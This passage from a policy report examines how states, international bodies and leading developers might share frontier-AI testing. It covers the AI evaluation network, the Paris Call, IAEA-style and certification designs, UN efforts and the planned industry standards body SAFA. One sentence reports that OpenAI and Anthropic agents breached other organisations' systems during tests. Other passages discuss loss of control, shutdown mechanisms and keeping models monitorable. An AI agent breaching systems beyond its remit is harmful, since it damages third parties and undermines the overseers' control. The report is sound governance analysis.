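The United States was the only member that did not take part in the third exercise, but it has not left the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of testing practices the members had agreed on. The other members carried on without the strongest one, which fits Keohane's argument. This is weak evidence, though, because the exercise was a modest piece of research and the members never had to decide whether to keep paying for an expensive service that the United States had abandoned. The exercises also proceed slowly for a field in which developers release new models every few months. The members published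 their first results from the third exercise in July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* still counted only three published exercises in November 2026.

The members divided the work unequally. Singapore ran the fraud and leakage tests and led the analysis, while France and South Korea ran their own variations. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks and the tools for them, and translated and annotated the Kiswahili material.

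A small group can save money by dividing work in this way, since Singapore does not need to train its own Kiswahili experts and Kenya does not need to buy the computing power. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* says that to evaluate models independently, a country must be able to run and repeat tests, publish its findings and keep its funding from year to year. The records do not show whether Kenya could have repeated the exercise alone. If it could not, it would depend on Singapore or the United Kingdom much as it might otherwise depend on a hegemon.

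### Common guidance without powers of inspection

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is aimed at independent evaluators, including those outside the Network's member countries. It covers tests that a computer can grade, usually with the help of another AI model. It advises evaluators to decide exactly what they want to measure before choosing a test, and to compare automatic grades with human judgements on a sample of answers. It also explains how to draw out a model's full ability, because a poorly worded question can make a capable model look weak.

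An evaluator working for Malta could use this advice to test how well ChatGPT answers science questions in Maltese. But the minister's more pressing question was whether the model refuses to help with fraud, and the document explicitly excludes refusal testing. It also excludes tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. The AI Security Institute reported that the members, meeting in Seoul in July, planned further guidance, particularly on agents.

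The document also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice, though it recognises that independent evaluators often have little money. The answer could decide whether a poor country can follow the guidance at all.

The Network has no powers of inspection. It can publish a good method for testing a model, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model, and it cannot check what the developer has said about it. The EU's legal powers over developers do not extend to the other nine members. The British AI Security Institute, which coordinates the Network, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not trying to impose requirements on frontier developers. It prefers to work with them on practices that could later become formal standards. This makes it easier for developers to cooperate, but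 it gives the institute no remedy if one refuses.

### The Paris Call

A different group of states made a more ambitious promise in November 2026. On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a video meeting with about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers. It produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose commitments appear in Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The signatories agreed to:

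- develop a common framework for assessing and managing risks, with shared technical standards that make it possible to compare models
- publish evaluation results in a uniform format, apart from sensitive details
- warn one another about serious incidents, especially cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems.

The text also calls on developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluations, and build ways to shut models down.

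The six states that signed at the launch were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) also lists four civil society organisations and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. The Canadian technology site BetaKit noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the declaration remains open to others. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended the meeting, as did the leaders of Japan and the United Kingdom, whose countries also did not sign at the launch.

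The six states that promised shared evaluations do not include Singapore or the United Kingdom, the two governments that led the Network's latest joint test. Of the six, only France and Canada have national institutes in the Network. Finland and the Netherlands are represented there through the EU, which sent no official representative to the Paris meeting.

The French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Keohane expected a regime's own members to punish cheating, so he would not have considered the lack of penalties fatal. But members have to know about cheating before they can punish it. The planned public directory of evaluation results could help, since anybody could see that a signatory's newest model was missing from it. Other commitments are harder to check. For example, a developer could claim to support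 independent evaluation after giving one outside tester a few days with a model.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the expertise of UK AISI and wants AI to be prominent when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so it could bring in the states whose absence matters most. But its size and divisions would make it harder for members to agree on what to test and to notice who was not contributing.

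For now, evaluators may gain more from OpenAI and Anthropic signing than from most of the states signing, because these companies control access to models that the governments want to test. But both companies are American, and if Politico's report of the White House's September request to them is right, a French evaluator could still have to wait for the US government.

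## The case for an international AI body

The Network has ten members, and six states signed the Paris Call at its launch, so most governments had no say in either. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion of AI, according to Secretary-General António Guterres (Noroeste, *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*). An international body might win these countries' trust more easily than a leading state could. But it would start without money, models or any means of pressure, and the main proposals differ on where it would get them.

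### The main designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. Contributors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and academics such as Duncan Snidal, who had argued decades earlier that cooperation is possible without a hegemon. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed design for one organisation, which would certify countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that build on one another: regulation within each country, an international agency to monitor it, an agreement to keep advanced chips from countries that fail the agency's checks, and a partnership led by the United States to build the most capable models.

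The proposals are vaguer about money than about tasks, so some of the funders below are inferences from who the members would be.

| Institution | Main job | Likely funders | Power over others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | Assess the science of AI's risks and benefits | Governments | Only its reputation |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | Governments | Whatever monitoring states accept |
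| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Buy or build advanced AI and share it | Governments, development programmes, companies | Can refuse access to its technology |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Research how to make AI safe and how to test it | Governments, perhaps companies | None |
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | Audit and certify national regulation | Governments | Members restrict trade with uncertified countries |
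| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Set standards, monitor developers and data centres, spread the benefits of AI | Governments | Members withhold advanced chips |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Build the most advanced models | The United States, its allies, companies, investors | Controls the models |

The Commission would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research but does not tell governments what to do. Ho and colleagues doubted that it could easily repeat the IPCC's success. The IPCC's latest assessment at the time had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was thin. With so little settled science, governments would find it easier to distort the findings to suit their interests.

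The Safety Project would be closer to CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would give leading researchers the computing power and model access to develop better tests and safeguards, which it could publish for every country to use. But developers might refuse that access because outsiders could copy a model or learn how to build it. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies where dangerous models are most likely to appear. Ho and colleagues thought the access problem was manageable for some work. Researchers can develop many tests by querying a model remotely. Studying a model's internal workings requires a copy of it, but an older model may be enough.

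A Frontier AI Collaborative might interest Malta more, because it could commission a model that works well in Maltese. The Collaborative would also face an awkward choice, since a general-purpose model useful to many countries could be dangerous if some of them had it.

The Governance Organization comes closest to supplying shared safety infrastructure. Its monitoring could range from asking countries to report on themselves to sending inspectors to large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. They also worried about speed, and suggested that a smaller group of leading or like-minded states might have to handle urgent risks first. Relying on such a group would bring back the arrangement that a global body is supposed to improve on.

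Belfield's allied partnership is the most expensive design by far. He compared it with the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which American allies contributed to the costs and received technology and early deliveries according to how much they paid. The computing clusters might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The allies would also bring things the United States needs, such as Dutch chip-making machines, Taiwanese chip factories and British researchers, which would give them some influence over the project. Belfield ranked the partnership above a private or a purely national project on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. It has an obvious weakness as a source of tests for others, because a Maltese official might trust several democratic governments more than OpenAI but would still be relying on a report from the model's owners.

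Several of these proposals start small. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an earlier version of an international AI organisation, which would begin as a forum for debate and take on regulatory powers as its support grew. Belfield expected his agency to develop out of the Network's joint work and a series of international AI summits. In both plans, the hardest step, giving the body power over states that disagree with it, comes late.

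### Certifying countries

The organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed would get around this problem by borrowing its power from its members' markets. It would audit countries and leave the companies to national regulators. The process has four steps:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for AI oversight, working with regulators and developers.
2. Each country writes the standards into law and supervises its own developers and data centres.
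3. The organisation checks the law and the country's ability to enforce it, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Members refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

The standards might require a country to license the largest models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A developer would have to describe its data and hardware to the national regulator before training began, and someone would have to assess the risks. The organisation would not need to test the model itself.

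The International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, audits states but cannot punish them. Other countries can turn away or detain ships from a state that falls short, usually a stronger threat than anything the agency could do. Aviation has a comparable audit system. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, examines whether a country's measures work in practice and publicly lists the weakest performers.

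This design depends more on the size of the markets that require certification than on the quality of the organisation's laboratories, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a country's AI developers earn 100 a year abroad, and that proper regulation would cost the country 30 a year. If the states that require certification account for only 10 of those earnings, the country does better to give up the 10 and stay unregulated, however good the organisation's evaluators are. If they account for 60, it does better to regulate. Even a basic auditing office could therefore change a country's behaviour if the United States, China and the EU all required its certificate.

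The threat to ban imports would not be very credible if the uncertified country were the United States, because losing the best available models could hurt the importers more than the exporter. Members would have to give up American AI and other products that depend on it. Malta, for example, would have to cancel the ChatGPT subscriptions it is giving its residents. Restricting chip exports would hardly help, because American companies design most of the advanced chips. The system would therefore put the most pressure on countries with smaller AI industries, although the most capable models come from the two leaders.

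Members might also leave enforcement to one another, since a country that bans a popular product bears the consequences at home. Trager and colleagues suggested making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that stopped enforcing them would risk losing its certificate. This would reverse the usual coordination problem, because governments would need to act together to avoid enforcement. But if one very large market left, others might follow.

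National supervision also protects trade secrets. Developers and their home governments would be reluctant to let an international inspector see how they train their best models, because the inspector might pass the information to a rival. Under this design, only the domestic regulator sees that information. The organisation would still need some knowledge of the technology to write good standards. For example, a standard might cover every model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. If a developer then found a method ten times as efficient, equally capable models could fall below the limit, but the developer would have good reason to keep the method secret. Trager and colleagues considered letting a state recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, though they expected such advice to have less influence.

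For countries that cannot afford a regulator, the organisation could monitor firms directly at the government's request and leave any penalties to the country. This would spread the cost of scarce experts, but it would help Malta only with developers on its own territory, and its minister had asked about a foreign model. A certificate for the United States would indicate that an American regulator supervised OpenAI properly, but not whether ChatGPT refuses to write a phishing message in Maltese.

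### What nuclear inspectors can count

The other well-known model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. In 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, called for a similar authority that could inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and limit how companies deploy their models. It would focus on threats to humanity's survival and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say, so it might not cover Malta's worries about fraud.

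Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly still preferred a body like the IAEA in October 2026. His support matters because inspectors would need his company's cooperation. But a developer gives up very little by endorsing an agency that does not exist. How it treats existing testers is better evidence of its intentions, and OpenAI let UK AISI examine GPT-6 Astra before release.

Trager and colleagues recount that Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared independent inspection to the inspection of a lift. A notice from an outside inspector would be more convincing than one saying that the building's owner had checked the lift.

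The IAEA's work depends heavily on counting. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are hard to produce and impossible to copy. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough for a country to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they can measure. If a plant begins the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 90, it should have 410 left. A measurement of 409 is reassuring, but 395 means that nearly two significant quantities are missing. Even for nuclear material the method has limits, because ordinary measurement errors can exceed 8 kilograms in a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium.

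A trained AI model is a computer file. Copying it does not use up the original, and there is no set number of copies at which it becomes dangerous. The danger depends on what the model can do, which its developer may discover only after training it. An AI inspector would therefore have to test the model's behaviour, using methods that rival governments accept.

The politics of AI also differ from those of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers had a reason to support the IAEA because they all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Supporting it was easier because inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) verify the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency with the same exemption would inspect countries with little advanced AI but not the United States or China. If it did inspect those two, each would worry about what the other might learn. Trager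 and colleagues also pointed out that the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where decisions are slow and highly political. The United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions.

Building such a system takes time. The IAEA opened in 1957 with rules covering only research reactors and small power reactors, and according to Belfield, it took another thirteen years to agree on its model for wider inspections. Its membership has since grown to 178 countries.

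The IAEA has also depended on a leading state from the start. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and the United States has long paid about a quarter of its regular budget and made voluntary contributions as well. American national laboratories develop measuring equipment for the agency, and Los Alamos has trained its inspectors since 1980. The agency also depends on governments for information. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, it decided to consider evidence from national intelligence services. It limited which staff could see this evidence, punished leaks and kept its own ability to check what governments told it. But a government with good intelligence could still choose what to share.

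The IAEA's history supports the case for an international AI body less than it first appears to, because the agency still needed American support. It showed that a leading state will sometimes pay for an institution it does not fully control, as long as it wants the results. In Olson's terms, the United States may have gained enough from preventing the spread of nuclear weapons to bear a large share of the cost. An AI agency would have to offer the United States a similar gain while examining the products that American companies hope to sell.

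### Advanced chips in place of uranium

Belfield answers the objection that AI has nothing like uranium by arguing that training a model requires physical resources, even though the model itself is not physical. Training takes huge data centres, a lot of electricity and large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Goods on the international control list for nuclear technology have 6 to 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in making advanced chips have one to three. Belfield thought a useful register of these chips could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

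His proposed Secure Chips Agreement would copy the NPT's restrictions on exporting nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that complied with the agency's standards. Because newer chips soon make older ones uncompetitive, a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agency for long. The rules would affect almost no one else, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips would be covered.

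The comparison has a serious weakness because the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model keeps changing, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as they are today. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. An agency that watched only the biggest data centres would see the first developer to reach a dangerous capability but might miss later ones that needed less computation. Belfield accepted that his proposals would be much less compelling if more efficient methods, or training spread across many sites, made large clusters unnecessary.

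Counting chips also reveals little about a finished model. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so someone who stole a copy, or downloaded an open-weight model, could use it without a large data centre. A chip register could help an agency find out who can train a frontier model, and perhaps check whether a training run took place, but the agency would still need evaluators to find out what the model does.

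Some critics object that countries do not agree on how serious the risks of AI are, whereas they largely agreed about nuclear weapons. Belfield replied that the main governments already see advanced AI as a possible threat to national security, and that evaluations would supply further evidence. This is reasonable, but governments would have to trust the evaluations before creating the body that is supposed to make evaluations trustworthy.

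Chips would give the agency some power, though most of it would belong to the countries that control the supply. Belfield listed these as the United States and its partners Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He admitted that the agreement might look unfair to countries outside this group, encourage smuggling and antagonise China, but noted that it would offer China a way to regain access to chips, which existing export controls do not. He thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. It would then resemble the small group of states more than a global institution, with the United States as its indispensable member.

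### What the United Nations has started

No existing organisation closely matches these designs. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) described a patchwork of overlapping efforts with no central regulator. International organisations were already active, launching 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 from national authorities in the same inventory.

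The UN has since created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, much as Ho and colleagues' Commission would, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss policy. Neither can inspect a developer or certify a country, but the panel has taken up a question close to Malta's. A recent panel brief stressed the value of testing models in local languages. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member, warned that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*.

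Guterres made a more ambitious request on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He urged member states to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries to implement these measures. At the closing press conference he asked only that states "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to handle the follow-up.

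Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that the framework was a structure within which countries could build their own safety arrangements, not a treaty or a regulation, as Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported. It would not create an international inspector. Guterres told the summit that he did not assume one model would fit every country. He wanted assessments that governments could compare, a common vocabulary and more local capacity to test, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

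This modest aim has an advantage, because comparable tests would let Malta use another country's results without first giving an international body power over anyone. But many countries have little existing capacity to build on. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six.

Money is the next difficulty. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries develop AI skills and test systems under local conditions, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. The summit's final declaration named no donors and contained no firm financial commitments, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The UN has a network of 27 centres of expertise in five regions, which might eventually host some testing. Participants in the July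 dialogue also discussed sharing computing power within regions, but this remains a proposal.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, suggested a more direct way to gain power over developers. She thought sellers should have to let buyers shut off a model in an emergency as a condition of purchase. She also wanted an AI company to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. A country with fewer than 300,000 people would struggle to impose such terms alone, but a large group of buyers might succeed.

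In a video message to the summit, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles. This is close to the mechanism that Trager and colleagues proposed, but with a signature instead of an audit. That would make it much weaker, because a developer can sign a set of principles without changing anything it does. The EU's large market could give the idea some force, but only if its member states agreed to shut out companies that refused to sign.

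### American and Chinese participation

Support for some kind of control is growing among other countries. By the time of the summit, 32 states and the European Commission had backed a separate call by Norway and Finland to control frontier models. The position of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, is less encouraging. The UN expected a senior American diplomat and several Chinese experts in Bridgetown, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had made a commitment. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the two countries compete for the lead.

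In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. He complained that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, particularly with poorer countries. The proposal emphasised access to AI more than inspection, so it looks more like Ho and colleagues' Collaborative than the IAEA. It may attract governments that American export controls have shut out. But an organisation that a leading state founds, hosts and supplies with technology would face the same doubts about its independence as an American testing centre.

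The worst result for countries that depend on others' tests might be two rival organisations, one led by the United States and one by China. A ministry that used ChatGPT for public services and a Chinese open-weight model for its own documents would then face two sets of standards. If each organisation also restricted trade with countries that the other had certified, the ministry might have to give up one of the models, whatever the tests had found.

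## The case for the leading developers

A government or international agency that wants to test an unreleased frontier model has to ask its developer for access, and often needs the developer's help to run the tests. Some people in the industry therefore think the leading developers should supply testing and standards themselves.

### Models, staff and speed

A developer can test a model throughout its training, with or without safeguards, and knows what data went into it. The Maltese minister asked whether ChatGPT refuses to help with phishing as reliably in Maltese as in English. OpenAI could test this before every update. An outside institute would have to learn that an update was coming, ask for access and repeat the test each time.

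Developers can also move people to a problem quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well it does what its developers intend). Dozens of technical staff had already switched to this and related safety work, and more than 100 others were due to join them, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Most governments probably don't employ that many people who could do the work.

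Money is also part of the argument. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, thinks a testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract the best specialists and pay for large-scale tests (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

Leading developers can also act faster than standards bodies. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares developers' own safety policies with international standards, notes that standards bodies review their documents only every few years. If test questions leak into training data, a developer can write new ones within weeks, whereas a formal standard that named the old questions might stay out of date until its next review. But a company can weaken a rule as quickly as it can improve one, and a slow process that needs wide agreement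 gives outsiders some protection against that.

These strengths don't make a developer good at testing for others, since it designs its tests around its own products and decisions. They also don't guarantee that its tests are safe. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents breached other organisations' systems during tests.

### A single leader or a consortium

A dominant developer could influence the others without offering them any service. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes how it works in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, but admits that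 being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the bargain is good, because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate and because a company can set an example from second place. In any case, setting an example doesn't provide anyone with test results, so Malta would benefit only if the practice that spread happened to cover its residents' concerns.

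A lead in AI may also be too short to build a service on, whereas Britain was the leading trading nation for decades. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He had a reason to stress this, since short leads made his company's six-week delay look like a bigger sacrifice. If he is right, though, a four-month lead would end well before Malta's free year of ChatGPT did.

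How much a developer's lead matters depends on the service. A developer can write a good test for phishing without having the best model, but it needs the lead to see a new danger before anyone else or to test other models with a more capable one of its own. Even then, its rivals would be reluctant to hand over an unreleased model, because a competitor could learn from it.

A consortium avoids some of these problems. It can keep working when the lead passes from one member to another, and its members can pay for a separate staff that keeps their secrets from one another. They may also have a selfish reason to pay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a joint testing programme costs 60 a year and saves each large developer 30 a year on average, because a serious accident at one company would bring lost customers and harsher rules for all of them. No developer would pay 60 alone, but three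 together would gain 90, so they could pay 20 each and each come out 10 ahead. They would be a k-group in Snidal's sense, though a fourth developer that stayed outside would gain 30 and pay nothing.

The consortium, like a leading state that pays alone, would have little reason to add tests in Maltese, because other developers would hardly be harmed if criminals used ChatGPT to defraud a few hundred people in Malta.

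### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis proposed that the United States lead in creating a standards body for frontier AI, instead of a new federal agency. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the plan for SAFA to this proposal. The proposed body would test the most powerful systems before release. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Hassabis was open to either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. In August he stepped down from running Google's AI work and said he would give more time to policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

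The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest account in Chinese, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. These explanations could both be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

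Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a safety standards body by the time Amodei called for a slower pace of development on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to set up the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Most of what outsiders know about SAFA comes from that article's unnamed sources.

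李 lists four functions:

- supporting tests by third parties before a developer releases a model
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' voluntary safety promises into specific standards
- certifying independent auditors.

The third of these would start from existing documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluator METR, counted twelve companies that had published policies on how they test for severe risks and respond to them. Twenty had promised to publish such policies, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A standard could at least make the published policies easier to compare.

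The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US government's testing centre, then still called CAISI, already tested models, but some people in the industry doubted that it had enough expertise and money to keep doing so as models became more complex. Those doubts may be justified, but they come from companies that would rather do the testing themselves.

The companies reportedly approached a candidate for chief executive, Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Others under discussion for senior posts included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the investor David Friedberg and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises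 the government's testing centre and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The companies had not yet contacted everyone under consideration.

Meta stayed out, and Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. His company argues that each developer should be responsible for making its own products safe. SAFA's planners did not expect to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models in the first round of assessments, but might do so later if SAFA decided that those models had become capable enough.

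In October, a news aggregator reported that SAFA had formally launched, but the report remains unconfirmed. OpenAI's 30 November proposal for common safety standards did not mention SAFA. Until one of the companies announces a launch or names a chief executive, a government should treat SAFA as a plan.

### What SAFA would lack

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Almost every firm that trades securities with the public has to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can demand their records. It can fine a firm that breaks the rules, or expel it, which in practice puts it out of the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, oversees FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

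| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms that deal with the public | Undecided; Meta expected to be outside at first |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None announced |
| Government regulator above it | Securities and Exchange Commission | None |
| Funding | Mostly its member firms | Probably the developers |

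FINRA also relies on industry money, so industry funding alone doesn't rule SAFA out as a credible regulator. SAFA's lack of penalties is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer would earn an extra 50 by releasing a model before its tests were complete (again, the numbers are invented). A fine of 80 would make it wait. If the worst SAFA could do was expel the developer, and the bad publicity cost 10, the developer would release the model early.

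Customers could supply some of the missing pressure. Malta could refuse to renew its ChatGPT scheme unless a certified auditor had examined the model. One small country would not change OpenAI's plans, but large buyers and insurers might if they all asked for the same certificate. The threat of losing customers would also work on companies that refused to join, though not on a developer that gives its model away for anyone to download.

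Unlike FINRA, which the commission oversees, SAFA has no government regulator that could reject a weak test if its members agreed on one.

### What developers already share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to help develop technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions that other companies could use. The Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit, and its tasks are to identify good practice, advance research and help organisations share information. It does not certify auditors or punish its members. SAFA's planners want a body with more power to act. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution, which may not solve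 the problem.

Some developers also publish testing software. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model holds simulated conversations with the model under test and another grades the results. This is a public good, and an evaluator in Malta could adapt it, though they would still have to check whether the grading was reliable in Maltese.

Embedded evaluators go further because they let outsiders see inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team from an organisation such as METR the same kind of continuing access as an employee. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Embedded evaluation comes closer to verification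 than anything else the developers offer. An evaluator inside OpenAI could, for instance, check that Maltese residents are using the same model a government institute tested.

Finally, some developers give selected outsiders access to capabilities that are too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber do this for people who defend computer systems. Both companies check who the users are, monitor what they do and can withdraw access, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The access is a club good, but it can produce a public good. If a defender in one country finds a flaw in a widely used program and the program's maker fixes it, users in Malta are safer too. However, each company decides who counts as a trusted user without independent oversight, and a defender who loses access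 may have nobody to appeal to.

### The White House accord and OpenAI's capability limits

On 29 September 2026 the developers made a broader promise at the White House. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories to the accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Meta therefore accepted auditors in principle, though it would not join the other developers' standards body. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Two months later there was still no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

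Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be in danger if even one company abandoned its voluntary commitments. He now wants a law requiring risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and the government could block a model that failed.

OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI may become compared with people. These limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

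Their argument for common limits resembles the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, and accepted the delay without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar care. A common standard would let a cautious company slow down without falling behind, provided the others kept to it.

OpenAI would use a measure called perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to decide when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text, and a lower number means better predictions. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4. The perplexity is therefore 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words.

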